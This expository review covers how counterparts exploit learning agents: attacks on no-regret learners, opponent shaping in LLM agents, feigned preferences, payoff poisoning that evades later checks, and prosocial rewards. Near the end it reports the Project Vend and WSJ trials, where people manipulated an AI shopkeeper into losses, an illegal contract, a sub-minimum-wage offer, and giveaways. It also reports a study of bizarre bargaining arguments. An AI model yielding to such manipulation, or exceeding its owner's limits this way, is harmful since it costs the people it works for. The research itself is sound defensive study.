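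*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) calls a strategy safe if it earns at least the minimax value on average over the whole match, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can't exploit anyone safely. The minimax strategy earns zero against every opponent, so the player never builds up a surplus to cover the losses that departing from it could bring. The same is true of the guard game. The thief's minimax strategy earns 2.4 from any guard, including the one with swapped values, so every attempt to profit from the swap risks earning less if the guard changes.

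Safe exploitation is possible when the opponent makes a *gift*, Ganzfried and Sandholm's term for a mistake that lowers the opponent's payoff even against the minimax strategy. Suppose the guard sometimes stays at home and covers neither site. On such a night the minimax thief earns $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 6 = 4.8$ on average, a surplus of 2.4 over the value of the game. The thief can then safely attack site 2 with certainty on the next night, because the worst possible result is zero, which is 2.4 below the value. If the guard is at site 2, the surplus is gone and the thief returns to the minimax strategy. If the guard is at site 1, the thief takes 6 and the surplus grows to 6.

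The thief has to calculate its surplus as an average over its own random choices, because it may have won on a given night only by happening to pick the uncovered site. If it risked winnings that came from luck, it could fall below the minimax value in the long run.

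## How a counterpart steers an agent that is still learning

A thief who attacks site 2 every night profits from a guard with swapped values only while the guard's policy stays fixed. A guard that keeps learning sees where the attacks fall and moves there. This stops the simplest kind of exploitation, but the way an agent learns is also predictable. A counterpart that knows how the agent reacts can choose each move to influence the agent's later moves.

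### Regret and swap regret

Regret is a learner's shortfall from the best single action in hindsight, and a no-regret learner's average shortfall shrinks to zero. The comparison takes the counterpart's moves as given, so it does not account for how the counterpart would have played if the learner had acted differently.

*Multiplicative weights* is a standard no-regret method. The learner keeps a running total $\sigma_i$ of what each action would have earned and plays action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta\sigma_i}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ is 0.1, an action 10 points ahead of another is 2.7 times as likely to be played, and one 50 points ahead is 148 times as likely.

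Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a broader class that includes this method. A learner is *$\gamma$-mean-based* if it plays action $i$ with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever some other action $j$ is far enough ahead:

$$\sigma_{i,t} < \sigma_{j,t} - \gamma T.$$

A learner is *mean-based* if $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. Such a learner gives the first round as much weight as the latest one, so early rounds keep affecting its choices long after they are played.

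*Swap regret* is a stricter measure. It sorts the rounds by the action the learner took and asks whether a different action would have done better within each group:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_{\pi(i_t),t} - r_{i_t,t}\big),$$

where $i_t$ is the action the learner took in round $t$, $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that action $i$ would have earned in that round, and $\pi$ assigns a replacement to each action. Ordinary regret allows only replacements that put the same action everywhere. A *no-swap-regret learner* is one whose average swap regret goes to zero, and it therefore has no ordinary regret either.

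### Learning with the right objective in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, learning does protect an agent with the right objective. Deng and colleagues prove this by averaging all the counterpart's moves into one mixed strategy. At least one action earns the learner its minimax value or more against that mixture, and a no-regret learner does almost as well as the best single action. A no-regret guard with the correct values therefore loses at most 2.4 a night on average in the long run, whatever the thief does.

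The counterpart can still earn a small surplus above the value of the game. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The learner wins 1 if they match, and the counterpart wins 1 if they differ. If the learner uses multiplicative weights, the counterpart can earn a surplus by alternating between heads and tails. After a round of heads, the learner's totals are 1 for heads and −1 for tails, so it favours heads just as the counterpart switches to tails. That round brings both totals back to zero, and the cycle repeats. The counterpart earns $\tanh(\eta)$ every second round, or about 0.05 a round when $\eta$ is 0.1. The learner never detects the pattern because it reacts only to totals.

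Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, give bounds that limit this surplus. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the learner has $m$ actions, the counterpart's total surplus is at most

$$\frac{\log m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

With two actions, 10,000 rounds and a step size of 0.01, the limit is 119, or 0.012 per round. A smaller step reduces the second term but raises the first, because the learner takes longer to abandon bad actions. If the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the limit grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average surplus per round approaches zero as $T$ grows.

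*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) finds that a counterpart can collect surpluses of this order from a family of standard learners, not just multiplicative weights. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), by the same researchers, shows that under certain conditions a counterpart can still collect a surplus of order $\sqrt{T}$ from learners whose scores contain random errors that average zero.

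### Teaching one response and then switching

Much larger gains are possible outside zero-sum games. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the counterpart chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and each cell lists the counterpart's payoff first. The 0.1 stands for a small positive number that shrinks in their proof as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
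| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The counterpart wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives the counterpart a payoff of 2. It can't get this by committing to a strategy in advance. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the counterpart gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 whichever column the learner plays, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

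Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the column with the highest running total. The counterpart plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Game over |

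In the first half, the counterpart teaches the learner that Left is good and Mid is terrible. After the switch, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds. Mid is now the best reply, but making up its deficit takes the whole second half, so Right leads until then and the counterpart collects 2 a round for 450 rounds. The counterpart averages 0.9 a round over the whole game, whereas it could have earned only 0 by committing. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan earns almost 1 a round against any mean-based learner if the game is long enough.

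The learner has zero regret in this example. It earned 50 from Left in the first half, lost 50 in the next 50 rounds and earned nothing from Right. Its total was 0, and no single column would have earned more. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 1 a round by playing Mid every time it played Right.

The learner loses here even if its objective is correct, because it averages over its whole history and the counterpart can predict how long the old rounds will keep Mid's total down.

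### Why low swap regret limits the gain

Deng and colleagues prove that a counterpart can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. Let $\alpha_b$ be the counterpart's average mixture over the rounds in which the learner played action $b$. If another action would have been clearly better against $\alpha_b$, the learner would have swap regret for not playing it in those rounds. So either $b$ is nearly a best response to $\alpha_b$ or the learner hardly ever played it. If $b$ is a best response, the counterpart could have received the same average payoff in those rounds by committing to $\alpha_b$, so by definition that payoff is at most the Stackelberg value. Averaging over the learner's actions, weighted by how often it played each, gives the result.

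The plan above works only because the learner violates this condition. Whenever the learner played Right, the counterpart played Bottom, and the best response to Bottom is Mid.

If a learner has only two actions, the ordinary no-regret guarantee is enough. The possible replacements are to play the first action everywhere, to play the second everywhere, or to exchange the two. The regret from exchanging them is the sum of the regrets from the two constant replacements, so it also stays small. The Left, Mid and Right game therefore needs its third column. (*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) extends the cap to games in which the learner has a limited budget, using a specially designed learner.)

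A counterpart can also secure at least roughly the Stackelberg value against a single no-regret learner, but this guarantee fails when there are several learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The counterpart gets 1 from one outcome and 0 from the other, and the learners settle permanently on the one that gives it 0. In a second example, the learners cycle through three outcomes and the counterpart averages −1/3, although even the least favourable Stackelberg equilibrium would give it 0. With several learners, a counterpart can still guarantee a lower value, calculated by allowing for correlation between the learners' moves.

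### Learning from the wrong objective

The protection in zero-sum games requires the learner's reward to be the exact opposite of the counterpart's. A wrong training objective breaks this condition, even if the owner and the counterpart have completely opposed interests.

In the earlier example, the guard's training objective swaps the values of the two sites, counting site 1 as 6 and site 2 as 4. The guard now keeps learning and has no regret. Suppose the thief attacks site 1 on 41 percent of nights and site 2 on the other 59 percent.

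| Guard's action on every night | Average loss in training objective | Average true loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cover site 1 | 2.36 | 3.54 |
| Cover site 2 | 2.46 | 1.64 |

The guard learns to cover site 1, the better choice under its training objective. Its regret on that objective goes to zero, so an owner monitoring only regret would see nothing wrong. On the true objective, it loses 1.90 a night more than it would by covering site 2, and further learning never closes this gap.

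The thief can bring its average close to 3.6 by attacking site 1 only slightly more than 40 percent of the time. This is its Stackelberg value against the guard's training objective, and because the guard has only two actions, no other plan can do better in the long run. A guard that keeps learning loses less than the one that learned to cover site 1 every night and then stayed fixed, which lost 6. But it does no better than the fixed minimax guard with swapped values, which also lost 3.6. Correcting the values would reduce the loss to 2.4.

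A learner can also have both a wrong objective and a slow learning rule. In the Left, Mid and Right game, suppose the learner's payoffs in the table are a misspecified training objective, and the owner's true payoff is the exact opposite of the counterpart's. Mid would then earn the owner 2 in every round. Under the 1,000-round plan, the owner instead loses 0.9 a round, leaving it 2.9 below what Mid guarantees. A no-swap-regret learner with the same wrong objective would hold the counterpart to about 0 a round in a long game, recovering 0.9 of the 2.9. Correcting the objective would recover all 2.9 in the long run, even with a mean-based learner, as long as it was also a no-regret learner.

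### How hard the best attack is to compute

A counterpart facing a fixed agent has a single-player problem. The same is approximately true against a mean-based learner if the state includes the learner's running totals. Deng and colleagues represent these totals as a point in space. The counterpart's actions move the point, and the learner's action depends on which region the point is in. The best attack is the most profitable path through these regions, but Deng and colleagues left open how to compute it.

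In zero-sum games, simple strategies are optimal or close to it. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis show that a fixed mixed strategy is optimal against a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, and that a computer can find it efficiently. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that best-responding to the learner's current mixture in each round falls short of the best plan by no more than the bound on the learner's regret.

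General-sum games are much harder. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) proved a first result for *fictitious play*, in which the learner always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the counterpart's best reward in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game and the accuracy required. They note that the proof concerns the difference between earning $T$ and earning $T-1$, which is negligible in a long game, and that fictitious play is not a no-regret method.

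*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) removed both limits. It showed that, against multiplicative weights, it is computationally hard even to find a plan that falls short of the best one by less than a certain fixed amount per round. The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game. *The Complexity of Strategizing* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis) extended the result to every deterministic mean-based learner whose rate meets a certain condition. Allowing the counterpart to randomise does not make the problem easier.

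The proof uses the same pattern of teaching and collecting. It starts from a network of points, some of them linked, and gives the learner one action for each point. The counterpart must first use some rounds to raise an action's total, and can then collect from that action while the total falls. If the counterpart has already raised the total for a linked point, another of the learner's actions has the highest total instead, and the counterpart gains nothing from it. To earn the most, the counterpart must therefore find a large set of points with no links between them, which is a well-known hard problem.

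These theorems offer an agent limited protection because they only rule out an efficient method that works for every game. Researchers have found efficient attacks for particular auctions and contracts, for games with two actions per player, and for learners with small memories. A counterpart can also profit without finding the best attack, for example by playing Top and then Bottom, which takes no computation.

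All these results assume that the counterpart knows the learner's payoffs. If it doesn't, it has to infer them from the learner's reactions, which takes longer when the learner is slow to forget. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) gives a method for finding a strategy that is approximately the best among nearby ones. The number of steps grows manageably with the size of the game but exponentially with the accuracy required.

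### Opponent shaping

The learners so far follow simple rules that a counterpart can analyse on paper. *Opponent shaping* applies the same idea to agents that learn by adjusting the parameters of a neural network. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2018, called *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA. An ordinary learner changes its parameters $\theta_1$ to increase its expected reward $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, treating the opponent's parameters $\theta_2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

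$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2(\theta_1)\big),$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on $\theta_1$ because the opponent learns from playing against the agent.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, describe three drawbacks of LOLA. It assumes the agent knows the opponent's learning rule, it relies on noisy estimates of higher-order derivatives, and it considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning. Later methods avoid these problems by treating a long series of games as one larger game, with the opponent learning between games. The shaping agent tries to maximise its total reward over the series and learns by trial and error how its behaviour changes the opponent.

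Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and chose each move by producing a single token. The "naive learner" saw the latest pair of moves and updated its parameters after each 20-round episode to increase its own reward. The "shaper" also saw a running count of all earlier moves. It updated only after five episodes, so it could learn from how the naive learner had changed.

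The shaper was tested on three games in which each player has two actions. The shaper's payoff is listed first, and "A" and "B" stand for each game's two actions in the order given.

| Game | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Chicken (swerve, go straight) | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |

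For comparison, they also trained pairs of naive learners. The last two columns of the table below show results averaged over three opponents with different starting policies. The Stackelberg values follow from the payoffs for a single round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Stackelberg value | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 1 | 3.97 | 0.04 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
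| Chicken | 2.00 | 3 | 2.98 | 1.02 |

In chicken, the shaper went straight until its opponent learned to swerve. This is ordinary commitment, and the result is close to the Stackelberg value. The opponent had no better reply, since going straight as well would have cost it 5. (The average of 2.00 for naive learners combines runs in which one player got 3 and the other got 1.)

The other two games show a more serious failure of learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper reduced its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. By the end, the opponent was cooperating with a player that almost always defected, although defecting would have earned the opponent at least 1 a round. A no-regret learner would have gone back to defecting. It also could not keep losing 0.98 a round at matching pennies, because one of the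 two constant choices always breaks even or better.

The opponents' training may have made them easier to beat. In matching pennies, the researchers cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, because at the usual rate two naive learners settled into predictable play. But the shaper's extra information does not seem to explain its success. When the researchers gave one naive learner a count of the earlier moves in the episode, it did no better in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed player did well with one pair of action labels but badly with another, which suggests that the starting policies decided the outcome.

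The opponents trained on their own true payoffs, so their objective was correct. The experiment is therefore evidence that a counterpart can exploit a learning process, but it did not test whether a wrong objective makes this easier. It also used one small model and very simple games, so it does not show whether larger models that negotiate in ordinary language would be as easy to shape.

Shaping can also benefit the learner. In a stag hunt, two players do best by hunting stag together, but hunting hare alone is safer. Pairs of naive learners averaged 1.30 out of a possible 4 because they usually settled on hare. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

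### Feigned preferences

A counterpart can also create errors in what the agent learns. Suppose the guard tries to learn the thief's preferences so that it can commit to the best coverage. The owner still loses 4 from site 1 and 6 from site 2, but this thief values site 1 at 6 and site 2 at 4. If the guard covers site 1 with probability $p$, the thief gains $6(1-p)$ by attacking site 1 and $4p$ by attacking site 2. The thief therefore prefers site 1 until $p$ reaches 0.6.

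The guard can discover this by trying different values of $p$ and watching where the thief attacks. It then does best by setting $p$ at or just below 0.6, so that the thief still attacks site 1. The owner loses about 1.6 a night and the thief gains about 2.4.

A thief who expects this can pretend to have the owner's values, 4 and 6, by switching to site 2 as soon as $p$ exceeds 0.4 instead of 0.6. The guard then sets $p$ at 0.4 and the thief attacks site 1, gaining 3.6 a night while the owner loses 2.4. The thief earns less on some nights while the guard is still experimenting. When $p$ is 0.5, for example, it gets 2 from attacking site 2 instead of the 3 it could have got from site 1. Once the guard settles on 0.4, the thief gains 1.2 more every night than it would have without pretending.

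No other pretence would earn this thief more. If it pretended to switch at a $p$ above 0.4, the guard would cover site 1 more often, and if it pretended to switch below 0.4, the guard would steer it to site 2. The best pretence makes the game look zero-sum, which leads the guard to its minimax policy, a policy it could have worked out without learning anything about the thief.

The guard's own payoffs are correct throughout. Its error is about the thief, and in Manheim's classification the thief is spoofing the guard's input.

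A counterpart can also mislead an agent before play begins by spreading false information about its rewards. McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, give this example, in which the victim chooses the row, the attacker chooses the column, and the victim's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In every equilibrium of the true game, the victim plays D and the attacker gets 0. If the attacker convinces the victim that it prefers R, the victim plays U. The attacker then plays L and gets 5, leaving the victim with 0.

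McMahan and colleagues also consider games with many stages and victims who allow for some uncertainty about what the attacker will do. They give an efficient method for finding the best lie in which the attacker pretends that one of its actions is always best for it. But the victim in their model reasons from the false rewards and does not learn from repeated play. A victim that kept learning would switch to D after seeing the attacker play L, so this lie would work for only a few rounds.

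### Corrupted payoffs

An attacker can also steer the agent more directly by changing the payoffs it observes. This makes the agent's training objective wrong even if the owner specified it correctly. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which several agents learn from their own payoffs and would normally settle at the only Nash equilibrium. The attacker alters the observations of just one agent.

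A simplified case with one agent shows how the attack works. Suppose that choosing a number $x$ earns the agent $100-(x-10)^2$, so the best choice is 10, and the attacker wants it to choose 8. The attacker makes the agent observe $96-(x-8)^2$ instead. The difference between the false and true payoffs is

$$4(8-x).$$

The attacker has to subtract 8 from the agent's payoff at 10 but nothing at 8, where the false and true payoffs are both 96. The corruption therefore shrinks to zero as the agent approaches the wrong answer. Someone who checked the agent's reports after it had settled would find them accurate.

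Yao and colleagues prove that this kind of attack can move the whole group to a different outcome even though the total corruption grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They measure how far the outcome moves, not what the attacker gains, but their test market shows how a rival could profit. Ten firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. At equilibrium, each firm produces about 16.4 units and earns about 13.4 a round. If an attacker makes one firm's best output appear 5 units lower than it is, whatever the others produce, that firm's output falls to about 7.3 units and its profit to about 6.3. The other nine firms expand, and each earns about 14.9. A rival that arranged the attack would gain about 1.5 a round, before paying for it.

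The attack is cheaper against agents that learn faster. Let the agents' typical distance from equilibrium shrink like $t^{-\alpha}$ after $t$ rounds, so that a larger $\alpha$ means faster convergence. The total corruption needed is then at most of order

$$T^{\,1-2\alpha/3}.$$

For the fastest rate considered, $\alpha = 0.25$, the exponent is 0.83. For $\alpha = 0.05$ it is 0.97, so the total corruption required grows almost in proportion to the length of the game. In simulations with ten firms, steering the fastest learners also took the least total corruption, because they soon reached the point where the attacker had little left to falsify. In simulations with larger markets, corrupting one firm moved the outcome less.

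The attacker needs to know the victim's payoff function. An owner who can estimate the total corruption in advance can choose a slower learning rate that still reaches the right equilibrium. But slower learning does not always help. In the Left, Mid and Right game, the learner lost because it reacted too slowly when the counterpart switched to Bottom.

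## Objectives that reward pleasing the other party

If an agent's training objective includes its counterpart's approval or welfare, the counterpart controls part of the agent's reward. It can offer its satisfaction in exchange for a lower price or a free item, at the expense of the agent's owner. The counterpart can do this without access to the data the agent learns from, which an attacker usually needs to corrupt an agent's payoffs.

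### How a bonus lowers the price

A *reservation price* is the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest a buyer will pay. Suppose a seller's goods cost 4 dollars a unit and a buyer values them at 8. A seller that maximises profit has a reservation price of 4. Now suppose that training adds 1.50 for each satisfied customer, and that any customer who gets a deal is satisfied. A sale at price $p$ then earns the seller a training reward of

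$$(p - 4) + 1.50,$$

while no sale earns it nothing. The seller therefore accepts any price from 2.50 up, and at 2.50 its owner loses 1.50 on every unit.

The buyer can find this threshold without knowing about the bonus. It starts with the range from 0 to 8 and makes one offer per visit, at the midpoint of the range where the threshold might still lie. The seller accepts 4, refuses 2, accepts 3 and 2.50, and refuses 2.25, 2.38 and 2.44. Each answer halves the range, so after seven offers it is $8/2^7$ wide, or about 6 cents. From then on the buyer pays 2.50.

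The same search also works on a seller with the right objective, but it ends at a price of 4. If the buyer and seller would otherwise have split the gains and settled on 6, the owner of the seller with the wrong objective loses 3.50 a unit. Correcting the objective would recover 1.50 of that, but the owner would still lose 2 because the seller predictably accepts any price above its threshold.

An owner may not notice the bonus in ordinary trading. It is the same at every price, so the seller still prefers 7 to 5, and both objectives favour accepting any offer above 4. Only offers between 2.50 and 4 reveal the error. The error can also do damage at higher prices if the customer's rating is separate from the sale, as in the shop that discounts for complainers. A buyer who was about to pay 7 can then complain and pay 5.50.

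The bonus also leads to sales that should not happen. If a buyer values the goods at 3 and they cost the seller 4, no price suits both. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) call this a scenario with no gains from trade. With the bonus, the two can agree on 2.75. The buyer gains 0.25 and the owner loses 1.25, so together they are 1 worse off than without the sale.

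### When the reward includes the other party's gain

A training objective can also count the counterpart's gain directly. Let the buyer value the goods at $v$, and let the seller's reward give weight $w$ to what the buyer gains:

$$(p-4) + w(v-p).$$

For a weight below 1, the lowest price the seller accepts is then

$$p = \frac{4 - wv}{1-w}.$$

For a buyer who values the goods at 8, this gives:

| Weight on the buyer's gain | Lowest price accepted | Owner's loss per unit |
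|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.00 |

The seller may have to rely on the buyer to find out $v$, and the buyer can lie. When the weight is 0.25, a buyer who claims to value the goods at 12 lowers the threshold from 2.67 to 1.33. This buyer gains by exaggerating how much they want the goods, whereas buyers normally hide it.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained "prosocial" agents that gave the other party's gains a weight of 1, so each agent's reward was the sum of both parties' gains. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and neither knew what the items were worth to the other. They took turns making proposals until one accepted, and if time ran out, both got nothing. When two selfish agents exchanged proposals, they divided the items fairly evenly,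 and each got somewhat more than half of the most it could have received.

The researchers then trained one selfish agent with a community of ten others, either one or five of them prosocial. The table shows how much of its maximum possible reward the selfish agent got from the prosocial ones. In some runs, each partner had a label that let the selfish agent recognise it.

| Prosocial agents among the ten | Selfish agent's turn | Without labels | With labels |
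|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 1 | Second | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 5 | First | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Second | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Once the selfish agent could tell its partners apart, it took nearly everything from the prosocial ones. A score of 1.00 means that it got every item it valued. The prosocial agents had a weak bargaining position because refusing a deal meant losing the other party's gain as well as their own. Even when offered nothing, a prosocial agent earns more by accepting than by refusing, whereas a selfish agent would lose nothing by refusing.

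This experiment changed the training objective but kept the task and the type of network the same, and the selfish agent learned by playing against its partners. It is fairly direct evidence that rewarding an agent for the other party's welfare makes it exploitable. The results include only the selfish agent's gain, so the loss to a prosocial agent's owner is inferred.

A different social reward did much less harm in negotiations with people. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, trained agents to divide books, hats and balls by chatting in English. Each side could score up to 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. Selfish agents learned to maximise their own points, $x$. "Fair" agents also lost reward for any difference from the partner's points, $y$:

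$$x - 0.75\,|x-y|.$$

The researchers trained three agents of each kind, with different practice partners, and each agent then negotiated with about 100 people. People scored 5.73 on average against the fair agents and 5.16 against the selfish ones. When a deal closed, the fair agents scored about 6.3 and the selfish ones about 6.8. But people walked away from the selfish agents in about 18 percent of negotiations, compared with 5 percent for the fair ones. When failed deals counted as zero, the fair and selfish agents' own scores did not differ significantly, so the fair reward did not clearly disadvantage the agents trained with it.

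Each person took part only once, so nobody could learn an agent's weaknesses and exploit them later. The fair reward also gives an agent a reason to refuse lopsided deals. If the agent gets 3 points and its partner gets 7, the deal is worth $3 - 0.75 \times 4 = 0$ to the agent, the same as no deal, and anything worse is not worth accepting. A prosocial agent would value the same deal at 10.

### Guilt and envy in games

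The penalty in the fair reward has two parts, one for being behind and one for being ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tested the two parts separately, in games with five players. If player $i$ earns $r_i$, its training reward is

$$r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0),$$

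where $N$ is the number of players. The first penalty works like envy and the second like guilt. Because players earn at different times, the researchers compared running totals in which older earnings gradually fade.

In the game Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing unless someone leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more remain, so greedy picking ends the supply. Ordinary selfish agents did badly at both. Agents with guilt solved Cleanup, with two of the five regularly doing the cleaning. Envy worked better in Harvest, where even a single envious agent could keep the supply going by fining the others for picking too much, though the fines destroyed much of what the group gained.

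A simpler game shows how guilt can reduce an agent's earnings. Two players sit in separate rooms, and one has all the apples. That player can press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other room. Pressing it can only reduce the player's own earnings. Guilty agents pressed the button significantly more often than selfish agents, which did not press it.

Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". They infer this from the fact that guilt produced cooperation only when the whole group had it, and do not measure how much a selfish agent could gain. A simplified model in their appendix suggests how the exploitation would work. Suppose that a cooperator earns $c$ and a defector earns more, $d$. If a share $s$ of a large group cooperates, a defector earns $s(d-c)$ more than the average. Guilt of strength $g$ reduces the value of defecting to

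$$d - g\,s\,(d-c),$$

which is less than $c$ when $s$ is greater than $1/g$. With $g=2$, guilty agents cooperate as long as more than half the group does. A few selfish agents in such a group can defect in every round and keep the extra earnings. If selfish agents become the majority, the guilty ones start to defect too, which limits how much anyone can take from them.

Researchers continue to add altruism and fairness to agents' rewards, as in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026). Others make helping conditional on how the counterpart behaves. The agents in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) earn reward for raising another agent's return after that agent helps them and for lowering it after that agent harms them, so a counterpart has to help them to get help in return. *Learning Robust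 Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defines an agent as robust to exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative.

Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, a preliminary draft, argue that three methods of training cooperative agents open new routes for attack:

- *Public beliefs* are estimates of each agent's private information, based on what everyone can see. An attacker could distort them even if the agents' observations were secure.
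- *Mean-field learning* replaces a large crowd of other agents with their average. Many changes too small to notice could together shift that average.
- *Sequential social dilemmas* are games like Cleanup, in which players choose over time whether to cooperate. An attacker could disturb an agent's network until the agent defects.

The draft tests only the attack on beliefs, in a game where two players must communicate to agree on a trade. Groups that were not attacked almost always reached the best policy after 1,000 training episodes, but groups with distorted beliefs often did not. The attacker could read the agents' parameters, and it harmed both players without gaining anything itself. None of the three attacks uses a reward for pleasing others, so the draft adds little evidence about what an agent loses through guilt or generosity.

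### An AI shopkeeper

Developers train language models to help the person they are talking to. When a model runs a shop, that person is a customer, whose interests differ from the owner's. In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. During the first phase, employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

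Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) and more shops. Claudius also got a supervising agent called Seymour Cash and better tools, including a record of what it had paid for its stock. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, the number of items given away fell by half, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

The supervisor deserves little of the credit. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which give up all the revenue from a sale rather than part of it, as a discount does. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started making money in spite of the supervisor. Better instructions helped, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals.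 The 80 percent fall therefore does not measure how much harder the agent became to exploit.

Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic reports that they shared many blind spots. For example, an employee proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January. Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents, and neither agent saw a problem until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A second agent can't catch a mistake that it also makes, just as extra raters add little when they all share one bias.

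Employees found other weaknesses. One convinced Claudius, without evidence, that his colleagues had voted for a particular name for the supervisor, and Claudius then announced that an employee named Mihir was the real chief executive. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage.

These failures probably have different causes. An agent trained to please would likely give refunds and discounts. Approving an illegal onion contract could come from ignorance of an obscure law, and an agent with a correct objective could still believe a false report of a vote. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The project did not change the training to test this.

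Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break the first-phase and second-phase versions in their newsroom. Huang, Payne and colleagues report in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that the reporters asked for a PlayStation "for marketing purposes" and free snacks for a company event, and showed the agent forged official documents. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the agent at one point offered everything in the machine for free, and that the team ended the trial after three weeks. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at over $1,000.

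The reporters were counterparts in the full sense. But the forged documents are an example of what Manheim calls input spoofing, and they might well have worked on an agent whose only objective was profit.

### Strange arguments for a low price

Huang and colleagues at Microsoft measured how often language models accept a bad price when the buyer gives a bizarre reason for it. The model was selling ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it and $8 to the buyer, as in the bonus example. The two had five turns to agree. The researchers counted a loss whenever the model accepted less than $4 a bean, since it would have done better to walk away.

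To find arguments that people might not think of, researchers gave a language model about 2,500 Wikipedia articles and had it turn each into roughly 12 bargaining strategies, about 30,000 in all. One buyer, inspired by an article on the mathematics of neural networks, claimed that its payment system had reached a mathematical limit of 3 dollars a bean. Another cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price at 2 dollars.

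GPT-5 played the buyer throughout. When it bargained with a copy of itself without these strategies, all 1,000 negotiations ended at a price that benefited both sides. With the strategies, some sellers lost money:

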